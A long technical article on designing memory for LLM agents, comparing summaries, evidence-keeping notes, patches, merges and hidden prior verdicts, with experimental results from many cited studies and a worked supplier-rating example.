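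All three did much worse than notes with the line items, for different reasons. The summaries often kept the total and dropped the items. mem0 kept the items but buried them among other figures, including an average of 38 numbers per memory that did not occur in the conversation. Some of these were correct calculations and others were invented, including a number of pens that would explain the false subtotal. mem0's recovery rate on arithmetic was between 0.09 and 0.12, whichever model read the memory.

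The search did no better, because the line items appeared once in the conversation and the wrong total appeared many times. Searching for the original items and quantities barely helped. *MemCoRe* (2026) describes a similar problem in another memory system, A-MEM. A-MEM kept nearly all the raw information but failed to retrieve close to half the evidence needed, because redundant entries crowded it out.

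Kwon then tried a single prompt that tells the model to keep every fact, quantity and unit needed to recompute the answer, and not to state the conclusion as established. When Llama wrote the notes, recovery rates ranged from 0.49 (logic puzzles, with Llama also answering) to 0.88 (arithmetic, with a stronger model answering). The prompt beat the LangChain summary by 18 to 32 points on arithmetic, depending on which model answered, and did about as well on logic puzzles.

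Most of the difference disappears when a stronger model writes the notes. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the notes and answered, the evidence-keeping prompt reached 1.00 on arithmetic, and the ordinary LangChain summary reached 0.91. mem0 did not improve with a stronger model, and extracted even more figures. The wording of the prompt also mattered less with stronger models. Four versions with the same meaning gave rates from 0.38 to 0.78 with Llama, but from 0.94 to 1.00 with Claude Opus 4.8.

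The evidence-keeping prompt helps most when the model writing the summary is cheap and space is short. In another test, Llama summarized sessions of about 25 turns, mostly irrelevant chatter, in which one dull rule, such as an exemption, determined a sum of money. As the length limit tightened, recovery from ordinary summaries fell from 0.46 to 0.00, while recovery from summaries written with the prompt stayed between 0.56 and 0.82. The same problem can arise in a supplier's file, where one contract clause may matter more than a month of emails.

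### Why a wrong value can be worse than an empty record

Storing only a wrong total can be worse than storing nothing. Kwon replaced the note containing only the wrong total with a blank one and kept the question and correction the same. With the blank note, Llama and Grok always declined to answer. With the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of trials and Grok in 57%, and Grok's wrong answer was always the stored one. The stored total is the right kind of number for the answer, and without it the model has nothing to put there.

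Not all models behave this way. Of the eight models Kwon tested on arithmetic, the four from OpenAI and Anthropic declined with either note. When Llama made its own mistakes instead of receiving a planted one, it declined in all ten cases. But a model that declines on one task may not decline on another. In a test with real booking conversations, Claude Opus 4.8 repeated a wrong time from its note in 49% of trials, compared with 0% when the note was blank. It always marked the time as unverified, but a program that reads only the time would miss the warning.

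Out-of-date memories can do similar damage. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested agents that navigate a space containing deadly squares. In one setting, GPT-4o succeeded 14.4% of the time when it relied on an outdated map and 28.8% with no stored map. Checking each entry before use removed most of the harm. In *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), models followed an outdated note even when an authoritative tool gave them the right value, and making the note look more recent increased the harm for the larger models. The system therefore has to supply the dates in a record, because a model may give extra weight to whatever looks newest.

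A supplier rating of 60 stored without reasons may still be a useful estimate when nobody disputes it, so an empty file isn't necessarily better. The rating becomes a liability when someone asks the model to correct it, because the reasons are gone.

### Forms that require an answer

Many systems ask a model to fill in a form that other software can read, and a required field can prevent the model from declining to answer. When Kwon required the answer to be a number, every model tested repeated the wrong total stored in its note, at rates from 49% for Llama to 100% for Grok and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4, which had never given a wrong total in ordinary text, repeated the stored one 72% of the time. When the note was blank, the models still filled in some wrong numbers, but they never gave that total.

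Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, found the same effect without any stored assessment. Usman asked models how people had responded to a social media post, but showed them only the number of likes and replies, not the replies themselves. GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in 1 of 40 trials when it answered in prose and in all 40 when a form required a value. When the form also allowed "insufficient evidence", the model never made one up.

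That option does not stop every model from inventing reactions. Even with it available, all nine open-weight models in the test invented them in at least 60% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90%. The type of field also mattered. For support calls with no transcript, GPT-5.5 always chose a customer mood when it had to pick one from a list, but in a required text field for a quotation, it wrote that none was available.

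A supplier rating should therefore allow "cannot tell" as well as a number from 0 to 100, with a text field for the reason. The system's builder should test whether the model uses this option. If it doesn't, ordinary software can set the rating to "cannot tell" whenever the supporting evidence is missing.

The same applies to actions. In Kwon's simulated shop, when the note lacked the customer's original request, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 always passed the case to a human if the system allowed it. Without that option, GPT-5.4 made the wrong exchange in 79% of trials and Opus in 4%. Weaker models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, usually made the wrong exchange even with the option.

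### When the evidence does not fit

Storing the evidence works only if all of it fits. Kwon lengthened the shopping lists while keeping the same limit on the note. A note of 300 characters had room for about 5 items, and one of 600 characters for about 14. While the whole list fitted, Llama's recovery rate averaged 0.88. As soon as one item was missing, it fell to zero, and it did so at the same list length for Claude Sonnet and Opus. (Over a chain of repeated compressions, a growing list runs into the limit in the same way.)

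The resulting error is hard to spot. If the note had room only for the notebooks, a model would add up only those and answer $28. A reviewer might recognize the disputed $55, but $28 looks like a new and careful calculation. In all 96 trials with incomplete lists, Opus gave such a partial sum without a warning.

Irrelevant items can crowd out relevant ones even when the relevant ones would easily fit on their own. In another version, the shopper bought four items and considered others without buying them. When the note listed items in their original order until it reached its limit, eight unbought items were enough to reduce recovery to zero for all three models. When the note listed only the four purchases, recovery stayed at or close to 1.00. With the automatic prompt, recovery was between 0.62 and 0.88 with up to 16 unbought items, though there were only eight trials at each point. Similarly,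 a month of routine invoices in a supplier's file could easily fill the space needed for the letter about the claim.

### Marking what is missing

A simple remedy is to record how much is missing. Kwon added a line to the incomplete notes saying how many of the original items they contained, for example 15 of 16. Opus then pointed out the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96 trials. Llama did so in only 6, and still gave an unqualified wrong sum in 62. The model also can't judge from a count whether the missing items matter.

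In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) found a similar benefit in an assistant that searches a historical archive. The archive had 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the search tool returned 20 at a time under the heading "Found 20 document(s)". In tests of this kind of omission, three recent models claimed more than the results supported in 62% of answers. They never overclaimed when the heading included the full total and a note that the list was incomplete.

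The incomplete wording also misled the checkers. Jeffries asked other models whether the search results supported false answers, such as the claim that the archive had exactly 20 documents from that year. Three models each judged 30 of these answers, covering three kinds of omission. They accepted the false answer in all 90 verdicts with the original wording and rejected it in all 90 with the fuller wording. Some of the fuller wordings also included instructions on how to treat the results, so the extra facts may not fully explain the improvement in the models' own answers.

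Instructions seem to help. *TurnCost* (2026) examined how coding agents respond when a tool cuts off its output. The agents narrowed their search in 76.9% of cases after a notice with advice on what to do, and in 44.0% after a notice without it. Only 50 notices lacked advice, and they may have come up in different situations, but advice takes little effort to add. In the supplier's file, it could be as short as "two invoices unread; open them before lowering the rating".

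Markers are even more necessary because models are bad at noticing gaps. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models did poorly at detecting missing text but improved substantially when placeholders marked the gaps. The marker has to come from a program or model that still has access to the full source.

### Checking the note before storing it

When the system writes a note, it still has the full source. In Kwon's second remedy, it calculates the answer from each and rejects the note if the two answers differ. A note with only the notebooks gives $28 and the full list gives $46, so the system rejects the note. The check is ordinary arithmetic and doesn't rely on the model that will read the note. It caught all 456 incomplete notes in Kwon's tests. When a note passed, the model recovered the right answer 93% of the time.

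The check would not catch the misreading of the supplier's letter if the "full source" were a list of figures that the model had already extracted, because both calculations would use 2,000,000 and agree. The program has to search the text of the letter itself for the stored figure. A search for 2,000,000 in a letter about a claim of 200,000 finds nothing, and the system can then hold the entry for review. The same search works for names and dates if it allows for different ways of writing them. The search won't help if a bad scan has put the wrong figure in the text.

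A written judgment can't be checked by recalculating a total. A developer could ask another model to compare the note with the source, but that model may overlook what the note leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studied this problem in clinical notes written by AI. When a model reported possible errors, a later check upheld 32.2% of its reports of wrong doses but only 6.1% of its reports of omissions. The paper's explanation is that a model can quote a wrong dose from the note but has no text to quote when something is missing.

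Asking about specific documents is easier than asking what is missing. The system can list every document in the month's batch and ask whether the note cites each one, leaves it out as irrelevant, or leaves it out for lack of space. This won't ensure good choices, but it will leave a record of every omission.

### Links to the source record

If the source record still exists, the stored text can hold short statements with links to the documents that support them, instead of all the evidence. Kwon's experiments do not cover this case, because Kwon assumes that the original conversation is gone.

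Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, gave agents the same written lessons with and without access to records of the past tasks that the lessons came from. The average score over eight sets of tasks was 90.2 with access, compared with 87.0 without it. Agents with access also failed less often on tasks that they could normally solve without any lessons (4.5% of cases, compared with 6.5%). These agents were also told to open the original record when a lesson lacked detail, conflicted with another or came from a failed attempt, so the gains reflect the combined effect of access and instructions. In simulated text worlds, they opened a record in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% of runs on hard ones.

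A source may become relevant again long after the model has finished with it. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (Zheng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming agent that works from a short description of its current facts, guesses and tasks. Each entry cites by number the records it is based on, and those records stay unchanged in an archive. If a test fails later, the system can retrieve the evidence behind work that the agent had marked as complete. The agent solved 86.9% of 150 programming tasks, at almost the same cost as a version that retrieved evidence only for current entries, which solved 80.0%.

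Storing links between entries is also useful. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated an assistant that publishes software and other items after checking that they are safe. A program may pass because it relies on a signing key that is valid. Weeks later, someone mentions that the key has been revoked, but nothing links that news to the stored verdict. An assistant that stored its verdicts as separate facts published 62% of the items that had become unsafe in this way.

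In the other version, each verdict came with a list of what it depended on. When anything on the list no longer held, software changed the verdict to "unsettled" before the assistant saw it, and the assistant published only 0.3% of the unsafe items. The idea comes from truth maintenance systems, programs from the 1970s and 1980s that stored the reasons for each belief and withdrew the belief when a reason failed. Wang and colleagues also tried showing the assistant the supporting records and letting it draw its own conclusions. This was less reliable, and the assistant published 2.6% of the unsafe items.

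The method depends on a complete list of reasons. When a conversation mentioned the connections separately from the verdict, the writing model missed some, and the share of unsafe items published rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. A supplier rating has the same weakness if the model leaves the letter out of its reasons.

Links can also point to the wrong place. In the archive that Jeffries studied, documents and page scans were numbered separately, and nearly every document number was also the number of an unrelated scan. When the search results contained no scan number, models still gave one in 94% of answers. They used either an identifier from a link or the document's number, even though the latter was correctly labeled. Software should therefore create the links where it can, and check that each cited passage contains the stated fact.

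### Evidence that resists a short list

Most of these tests are synthetic, and the clearest results come from problems where a few numbers determine the answer. Kwon's booking conversations are closer to real use. Recovery rates were 0.46 for Llama and 0.97 for Opus when the notes contained the customer's own words, and 0.00 when they contained the wrong confirmation. But Kwon chose conversations in which the customer had stated the right time, so a single sentence was still enough to determine the answer.

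Many assessments have no short, checkable source. An analyst may sense from small changes over twenty letters that a supplier's management is becoming evasive. Kwon did not test cases like this and expects storing the evidence to help less with them. How common they are depends on the system. Kwon sorted 51 real conversations by hand and found a short, checkable source in 41% of ordinary assistant chats, 76% of conversations with tool use, and all of the records of agents at work. These figures are rough because there were only 17 conversations of each kind.

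When the evidence for a judgment is diffuse, a record can at least cite the two or three passages that influenced the judgment most, cite any that point the other way, and mark the judgment as an inference. A reviewer can then reread those passages and may disagree. No one can recalculate "evasive" from the passages, so such a judgment needs a fresh reading of the source record sooner than a sum of claims does.

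### A model record for the supplier

The record below is for the end of month 2 and still contains the mistake from month 1. No one has tested this exact design, but the studies above support its parts, and several proposals agree on the basics. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) gives each stored item an origin, a fixed creation time and a pointer to its evidence. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) keeps the original log in unchangeable pages with permanent identifiers, so that links to them always work. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends separating raw observations from extracted facts, inferences and later revisions.

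| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 9 January: a customer claims 2,000,000 from the supplier. Extracted from letter L-17, page 1. Stored in month 1. |
| Statement 2 | 12 February: a delivery arrived nine days late. Extracted from delivery log D-52, line 8. Stored in month 2. |
| Statement 3 | February: the supplier may be short of cash. Inferred from requests for early payment on invoices I-88 and I-91. Stored in month 2. |
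| Items omitted | 31 documents received. 4 cited above, 25 read and judged routine, 2 unread because of bad scans (I-90 and I-93). Open these two before lowering the rating. |
| Verdict (separate field) | 60 out of 100. "Cannot tell" allowed. Rests on statements 1, 2 and 3. Written in month 2. |

Each statement includes the date of the event and the month the system stored the statement, because an event may be discovered long after it happens. Each is also labeled "extracted" or "inferred" so that a reviewer knows how to check it. Software can check the figure in statement 1, but a person has to judge whether two requests for early payment suggest a shortage of cash.

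Because the verdict has its own field, software can change, hide or clear it without altering the evidence. Suppose an auditor opens letter L-17, finds that the claim is for 200,000, and corrects statement 1. The verdict depends on that statement, so the software marks the rating of 60 as unsettled, and the model has to produce a new rating from the corrected statements.

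## Choosing how to write each update

Separating the evidence from the verdict helps only if later updates leave the evidence intact. When new documents arrive, the model can rewrite the whole stored text, edit only named items, or add new notes without changing the old ones. It can also summarize each batch separately and then merge the summaries.

Suppose the supplier's record at the end of month 1 has two statements: "9 January: a customer claims 2,000,000 from the supplier (letter L-17)" and "No late deliveries so far". The correct figure for the claim is still 200,000. In month 2, one delivery arrives nine days late and there are two requests for early payment.

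| Method | What the record might contain after month 2 |
|---|---|
| Rewrite | "The supplier faces a large claim, has begun to deliver late and may be short of cash." |
| Patch | The statement about the claim is unchanged. "No late deliveries so far" has become "12 February: one delivery nine days late (log D-52)", and there is a new statement about the payment requests. |
| Append | Both January statements are unchanged, and two February notes follow them. The record now contains both "No late deliveries so far" and a late delivery. |
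| Summarize separately, then merge | The model summarizes February without seeing January's summary, then combines the two into an overview. The system keeps both monthly summaries. |

None of these methods corrects the 2,000,000, because none of them involves rereading the letter. They differ in how easily someone can find the mistake later, and in how much correct information they lose in the meantime.

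### Rewriting the whole text

The rewritten record reads well, but it leaves out the amount, the date and the letter number, and it makes one late delivery sound like a habit.

A full rewrite can lose almost all of the stored text in one step. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent working in the simulated apps of AppWorld with a store of advice that the model rewrote in full at every step. At step 60, the store contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the store to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no stored advice. The researchers call this "context collapse". They chose this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen. Software can catch them by refusing any update that removes most of the text, but a length check won't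 detect a change from "2,000,000" to "large".

Facts can also disappear gradually. In *Enhancing Incremental Summarization with Structured Representations*, Hwang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini models seven paragraphs about the same subject, one at a time. When Gemini Pro rewrote a plain-text summary after each paragraph, the summary covered 66.9% of the expected facts after the first paragraph and only 26.8% after the seventh. The share of its statements that were correct barely changed, from 74.7% to 73.3%, which suggests that the model was mostly dropping facts rather than inventing them.

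A good record can also deteriorate when a weaker model starts updating it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write lessons for household tasks, then had the much smaller GPT-5-nano continue updating them from the same demonstrations. The lessons became less useful to all three models that used them.

Rewriting can help by removing outdated statements, such as "No late deliveries so far". A system can get readable prose without the risk of repeated rewriting by storing separate items and generating a paragraph from them whenever someone asks. The next update should start from the items, not the paragraph.

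### Summarizing batches separately

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of summarizing whole books when GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens. In incremental updating, the model revised a running summary after each section of the book. In hierarchical merging, it summarized the sections separately, then merged the summaries in stages until one remained.

Four proofreaders marked confusing passages in GPT-4's summaries of 100 recent books. They found 840 errors in the incremental summaries and 353 in the merged ones. The most common problem was people or things introduced without enough explanation, with 7.3 cases per 100 sentences in the incremental summaries and 3.7 in the merged ones. The merged summaries also had fewer missing events, missing reasons, abrupt jumps, repetitions, trivial details and language errors. Only inconsistencies were more common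 in the merged summaries, and barely so, at 1.03 per 100 sentences compared with 0.97.

One likely reason is how many times the model handles each fact. With n sections, a fact from the first goes through n − 1 revisions in incremental updating, but only about log₂ n merges if the model merges summaries in pairs. For twelve monthly batches, that means 11 revisions or 4 merges. Chang and colleagues suggest a second reason, that updating is harder because the model has to decide what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganize the summary.

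Their results for Claude 2 fit both explanations. With sections of 2,048 tokens, 78.6% of sentences in the incremental summaries were free of errors, compared with 91.1% in the merged ones. With sections of 88,000 tokens, the figures were 90.9% and 90.3%. The average book had 190,000 tokens, so the larger sections reduced the number of steps from about 93 to 3. But with the larger sections, Claude 2 left out important parts of the beginning and middle of the book that the researchers examined closely.

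These scores measure coherence, not truth. The proofreaders read only the summaries, so they would have passed a clear sentence about a claim of 2,000,000 even if the figure was wrong. They preferred the level of detail in the incrementally updated summaries in 83% of comparisons, and in the merged summaries in 11%. Overall, though, they preferred the merged summaries by 54% to 44%.

Later studies checked the content of summaries and found a smaller difference. *BookAsSumQA* (Miyazato, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could answer questions about 30 books from their summaries. Merging scored higher than incremental updating with both models tested, and with GPT-4o-mini it did so for short, medium and long books. But the margins were tiny, with GPT-4o-mini's answers scoring 22.5 for merging and 21.9 for incremental updating on a 100-point measure of word overlap with the correct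 answers.

*Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compared merging with incremental updating, and found that the better method depended on the measure. GPT-4-Turbo wrote profiles of the main characters of 126 novels, and another model scored them from 1 to 5 against profiles based on experts' analyses. Merging had the higher average score (3.72 against 3.60), but incremental updating scored higher on events (3.58 against 3.36), and its profiles led to more correct answers about characters' motives (57.8% against 53.7%). For 47 shorter novels, reading the whole book at once gave the highest average score (3.95), but not the most correct answers about motives.

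Events and motives often depend on what happened earlier, which is missing from a model's input when it summarizes one section alone. The supplier's February file might include the sentence "As agreed, we will settle the rest in March". Without January's letters, the model can't determine what the supplier agreed to or how much is left.

Summarizing each month separately makes corrections easier. If an auditor finds that January's letter was misread, the system can summarize January again and repeat the merge. February's summary doesn't need checking for that mistake, because the model wrote it without seeing the error. In a chain of updates, every version after January might reflect the error. This works only if the system keeps the monthly summaries as well as the merged overview.

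### Appending notes and editing items

Appending protects old notes from careless rewording, but it also keeps notes that are wrong or out of date. Lu and colleagues argue that once a mistake is in an append-only record, later evidence often fails to override it. The supplier's record also grows every month, so it takes longer to read.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues propose a compromise, Agentic Context Engineering (ACE). Its store is a list of short items, each with an identifier and counts of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. After a task, the model looks for lessons in what happened in one call and writes only the new items in another. Ordinary software then adds them to the list, updates the counts and removes items that mean nearly the same as another.

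In a test on AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 53.3% with no stored advice. It reached 56.9% with a version of ACE that lacked the itemized updates and 70.3% with the full method. On a stream of financial labeling tasks, ACE cost $2.90 and took about an hour and a half, while the method that had produced the context collapse cost $17.70 and took 18 hours.

But the method needs good feedback. On those labeling tasks, accuracy fell from 70.7% without ACE to 67.3% with it when the model never learned the correct answers. On another financial task, ACE raised accuracy from 67.5% to 78.5% even without the correct answers. The counts also measure whether an entry is useful rather than whether it is true, so an entry about the 2,000,000 claim could seem helpful every month because it makes the rating easy to explain.

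ACE did less well in later tests. Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran it on AppWorld with Qwen3.5-27B, which completed 66% of tasks with no stored lessons. ACE raised this to 76% when it had the correct answers, but without them the model completed 65%. With GPT-5 Mini, ACE lowered the score from 14% to 10% even with the correct answers.

It is less clear whether ACE's benefits last through many updates. In *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift*, Hsu and Lu (2026) tested an updater modeled on ACE that made incremental edits to a customer service agent's written instructions. The share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts rose from 9.1% at the start to 21.5% after six updates and 23.6% after eight, then fell to 19.1% after ten. That drop is small for an average over five runs. The updater also diagnosed the agent's failures differently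 from ACE, so this is only indirect evidence about ACE.

Hsu and Lu's own system shows a clearer decline when its stored instructions aren't cleaned up. The system keeps each instruction as a separate entry and links entries that support or refine others. The model proposes operations such as adding, changing, removing or merging entries, and software applies them. Another step then searches the entries near each change for contradictions and duplicates, and repairs them.

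| Version | After 6 updates | After 8 updates | After 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches with cleanup | 53.0% | 59.4% | 66.1% |
| Patches without cleanup | 45.8% | 30.3% | 24.8% |
| Updater modeled on ACE | 21.5% | 23.6% | 19.1% |

Length can't explain most of the difference between the first two versions, because after ten updates the instructions averaged about 51,000 characters with cleanup and 55,000 without it. But cleanup used 6.3 model calls per update instead of 3.1, and the extra computation may account for some of the gain. The test covered only one agent model and one kind of work.

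In the supplier's record, a cleanup could reveal that "No late deliveries so far" conflicts with February's late delivery. But nothing in the record would cast doubt on the 2,000,000 unless another entry gave a different figure.

### Updating by field

Hwang and colleagues organized the summary into named fields. In their method, Chain-of-Key, the model summarizes the new document in the same format as the stored summary. It then matches the new fields with existing ones and specifies where each piece of information belongs. Software makes the changes there and leaves the other fields alone. For example, a new paragraph about a place might change the "Amenities" field and add a "Noise Level" field.

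The researchers measured quality with an F1 score, which combines the share of expected facts that a summary contains with the share of its statements that are correct.

| How Gemini Pro updated the summary | F1 after 1 paragraph | F1 after 7 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote plain text | 69.7 | 38.4 |
| Rewrote named fields | 82.2 | 74.7 |
| Updated only the relevant fields | 79.9 | 83.9 |

Most of the final difference came from using named fields, and updating only the relevant ones added another nine points. The method also beat a structured summary written from all seven paragraphs at once, which scored 70.1. So writing from everything at once is not always best, at least for these older models, which had room for only 6,000 tokens. But seven paragraphs is a short series, and the scores come from a single run.

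The method tended to keep too much detail, such as minor characters and a therapy dog in its book summaries. The design of the fields also matters. If the "claim" field holds only one amount, a new claim for 50,000 may replace the old one. A list of dated claims avoids this.

### Letting software apply the patch

A patch is safest when the model writes only the change and software copies everything else. If o(1), ..., o(k) are the model's operations, such as "add this statement" or "change this amount", then

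S(t) = o(k)(... o(2)(o(1)(S(t−1))) ...)

Any item that no operation targets is identical in S(t−1) and S(t). *PRECEPT* (2026), which uses this design for the security principles of coding agents, adds the condition that an edit applies only if its target still contains the text the model meant to replace. For example, an instruction to change 2,000,000 to 200,000 in statement 1 would fail if someone had already corrected the figure.

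Models are less reliable at writing standard software diffs, which specify changes by line number and surrounding text. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), 62.5% of the diffs that eight models wrote could be applied. The rest often failed because the models had misremembered line numbers or surrounding text. Sending the error message back to the model raised the success rate to 96.1%.

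A patch that changes the wrong place is more dangerous, because it may produce no error message. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) found that 14 to 20% of the diffs applied to configuration files gave a wrong result without warning. The paper proposes having the model name the item, the field and the new value. Software then finds the exact place and rejects the change if the target is missing or ambiguous. In a record with two claims, "change the claim to 200,000" is ambiguous, so the model has to specify the target, as in "change the amount in statement 1 to 200,000".

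The set of operations has to cover every change the model needs to make. In *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026), a model repaired scientific papers by replacing up to 40 numbered lines at a time. Software accepted a change only if the document still compiled and its citations and numbers appeared in approved records. It accepted 75% of the repairs, and the rest were all attempts to delete a line, which the format did not allow.

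Even accepted edits can damage unrelated text in the lines they replace. About 6% of them lost an unrelated sentence that Yang was monitoring, presumably because the model replaced too many lines. Targeting fewer lines reduces this risk. Yang's check on numbers could block a figure that isn't in the source, but it wouldn't detect that two figures from the source had been swapped.

The system also needs a plan for when a patch fails. *RMA* (2026), a system for research in mathematics, lets the model try once more. If that fails too, it allows a full rewrite, but discards the result if automatic checks find that the proof got worse. Yang's system also falls back on rewriting, and he advises counting how often this happens. Frequent rewrites remove much of the protection that patches offer.

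### Wrong items that no patch touches

Patches preserve wrong items as well as correct ones. If no operation ever targets the statement about the claim, the carry-over factor for its figure is exactly 1, and the figure will still be 2,000,000 after five years.

One remedy is to record when each item was last checked against its source. Each month, software can send the model a few items with their original passages, starting with those that affect the rating most or have gone longest without a check. Rereading one letter takes far less computation than rereading the whole file.

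### Learning from outcomes

In Lu and colleagues' method, the model makes a prediction, compares it with what happened, and rewrites its memory to correct the belief behind any error. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B predicted the main diagnosis at a patient's next hospital visit. It was right 55.2% of the time with this method, 43.4% with append-only summaries, and 35.0% with the full history in its prompt. The other two methods did not include feedback on earlier predictions, so the gain may come as much from learning the outcomes as from revising the memory.

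After a wrong prediction, the next one was right 54.8% of the time. This doesn't give a carry-over factor, because each visit has its own diagnosis to predict. The method's accuracy ranged from 34% to 64% depending on the model, so many of the next predictions might have been right even if the model hadn't learned from its mistake.

Lu and colleagues also tried the method without true outcomes, using another model's criticism as feedback. Accuracy on diagnoses fell to 30.8%, well below the append-only summaries. On stock prices, the average error was 1.545, worse than the same model's 1.499 with no memory. Weather forecasts worsened much less. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that criticism from a model that doesn't know the outcome can reinforce a mistake.

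Many assessments never get a clear outcome. A supplier rated 60 may survive for years, but that is weak evidence about whether 60 or 30 was the better rating. If the company stops using the supplier because of the rating, it may never find out what would have happened. The system could instead have the model predict something it can soon check, such as the number of late deliveries next month. A run of punctual deliveries might then lower an inflated rating. But it wouldn't correct the amount in the letter, and it might teach the model to give too little weight to claims in general.

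### Comparing the options

For a record like the supplier's, the evidence favours storing dated items in named fields, using software to apply the patches, and checking regularly for contradictions and duplicates. Separate summaries are a good alternative when each batch makes sense on its own.

| Option | Errors it helps prevent | Errors that remain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole text | Outdated statements left beside new ones | Lost details, vague wording, sudden collapse, old mistakes in new words | The model writes the full text each time |
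| Append only | Loss or rewording of old notes | Wrong and outdated notes, contradictions | Cheap to write, but slower to read every month |
| Summarize batches separately, then merge | Influence of one batch's mistakes on the reading of the next | Misreadings within a batch, missed connections between batches, losses in merging | One summary per batch plus the merges, and storage for every summary |
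| Patches applied by software | Accidental changes to items that the patch doesn't name | Wrong items that no patch touches, wrong new values, a growing store | Short outputs, some retries, and software to build |
| Patches with cleanup | The same, plus many duplicates and visible contradictions | Wrong items that nothing in the record contradicts | About twice as many model calls in Hsu and Lu's test |
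| Rewrites guided by outcomes | Beliefs that lead to wrong predictions | Mistakes that no outcome reveals, losses from rewriting | Usually three model calls per step, plus reliable outcomes |

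## Whether to show the model its earlier verdict

If the rating has its own field in the supplier's record, software can leave it out of the prompt when the model reads the next month's documents, so the old rating can't influence how the model reads them. But that rating may be a fair summary of many months of evidence, which the model would lose. Experiments show that seeing an old verdict often biases new ones towards it, but that hiding it corrects fewer mistakes than one might hope.

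### Random scores from an earlier round

Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models grade 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5, where 4 counted as a pass. The texts covered summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering, with five for each. GPT-5.2 wrote them to be competent but not excellent.

Each model graded each text under three conditions. The first prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also included an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. The text never changed, and the random prior score carried no information about its quality. The researchers collected 185,271 valid grades.

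The table compares grades given with the full metadata (revision notice, attempt number and prior score) with grades given without any of it.

| Model | Change in average grade | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
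| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

Seven models gave lower grades, with 95% intervals that exclude zero, and only Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Claude's interval runs from −1.139 to −0.245, so its average depends a lot on which texts it graded. Grades for code reviews hardly changed (−0.047 on average), while grades for the other three kinds of text fell by about 0.3 points.

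The design does not isolate the effect of the prior score, because the full metadata also included an attempt number and a different layout. In one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 with the full metadata, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. The drop seems to come more from telling the model that the text had failed before than from anchoring on the score. In a summarization task, however, each extra point of prior score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27.

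Some reaction to the prior scores would be reasonable if they were real, and nothing in the prompt suggested they weren't. All of them were failing grades, so the experiment can't show whether a high earlier score raises a new one.

### Wrong labels in a compliance system

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used real data from a system that checks messaging campaigns. People had sorted 441 cases into compliant, drifting and prohibited. An older classifier, based on Llama 3 8B, had labeled 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to judge all the cases again.

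GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62% of the 222 errors when it did not see the old label. Telling it that this was a re-evaluation made little difference (22.97%). When the metadata included the old, wrong label, it corrected only 11.26%.

The researchers made up a wrong label for each of the 219 cases that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1 judged 167 of these cases correctly without the label. When it saw the label, it switched to the wrong answer in 17 of those 167 cases (10.18%), and its accuracy on all 219 cases fell from 76.26% to 68.49%.

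Showing the old label therefore cut corrections by about half, but most errors remained even when it was hidden. In 65.77% of the error cases, GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong label as the old classifier without having seen it. Across both groups, GPT-4.1 judged 48 + 167 = 215 of the 441 cases correctly with the old labels hidden, four fewer than the old classifier, so replacing every stored label with its fresh one would not have improved overall accuracy. A system that hides old verdicts still needs a model that can judge the cases well.

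The experiment also measures only the harm from seeing old labels, because every label it showed was wrong. In a real store, about half of these labels would have been right, and seeing them might have helped GPT-4.1 with the 52 cases that it got wrong and the old classifier got right.

### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

An easier remedy would be to keep the old verdict in the prompt and tell the model how to treat it. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two instructions on the compliance data. One required the model to analyze each case step by step before deciding, and the other warned it to disregard earlier scores and other metadata.

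| Instruction | Errors corrected, old label hidden | Errors corrected, wrong label shown | Accuracy on the other cases, no label | Accuracy on the other cases, wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.62% | 11.26% | 76.26% | 68.49% |
| Step by step | 36.94% | 22.52% | 68.04% | 62.56% |
| Warning | 29.73% | 22.52% | 74.43% | 74.43% |

The warning worked quite well here. On the cases the old classifier had got right, showing a wrong label no longer reduced accuracy on average, although GPT-4.1 still switched to the wrong label in 7 of 163 cases. Step-by-step reasoning led to more corrections but also more mistakes on the other cases. With either instruction, GPT-4.1 corrected more errors when the old label was hidden.

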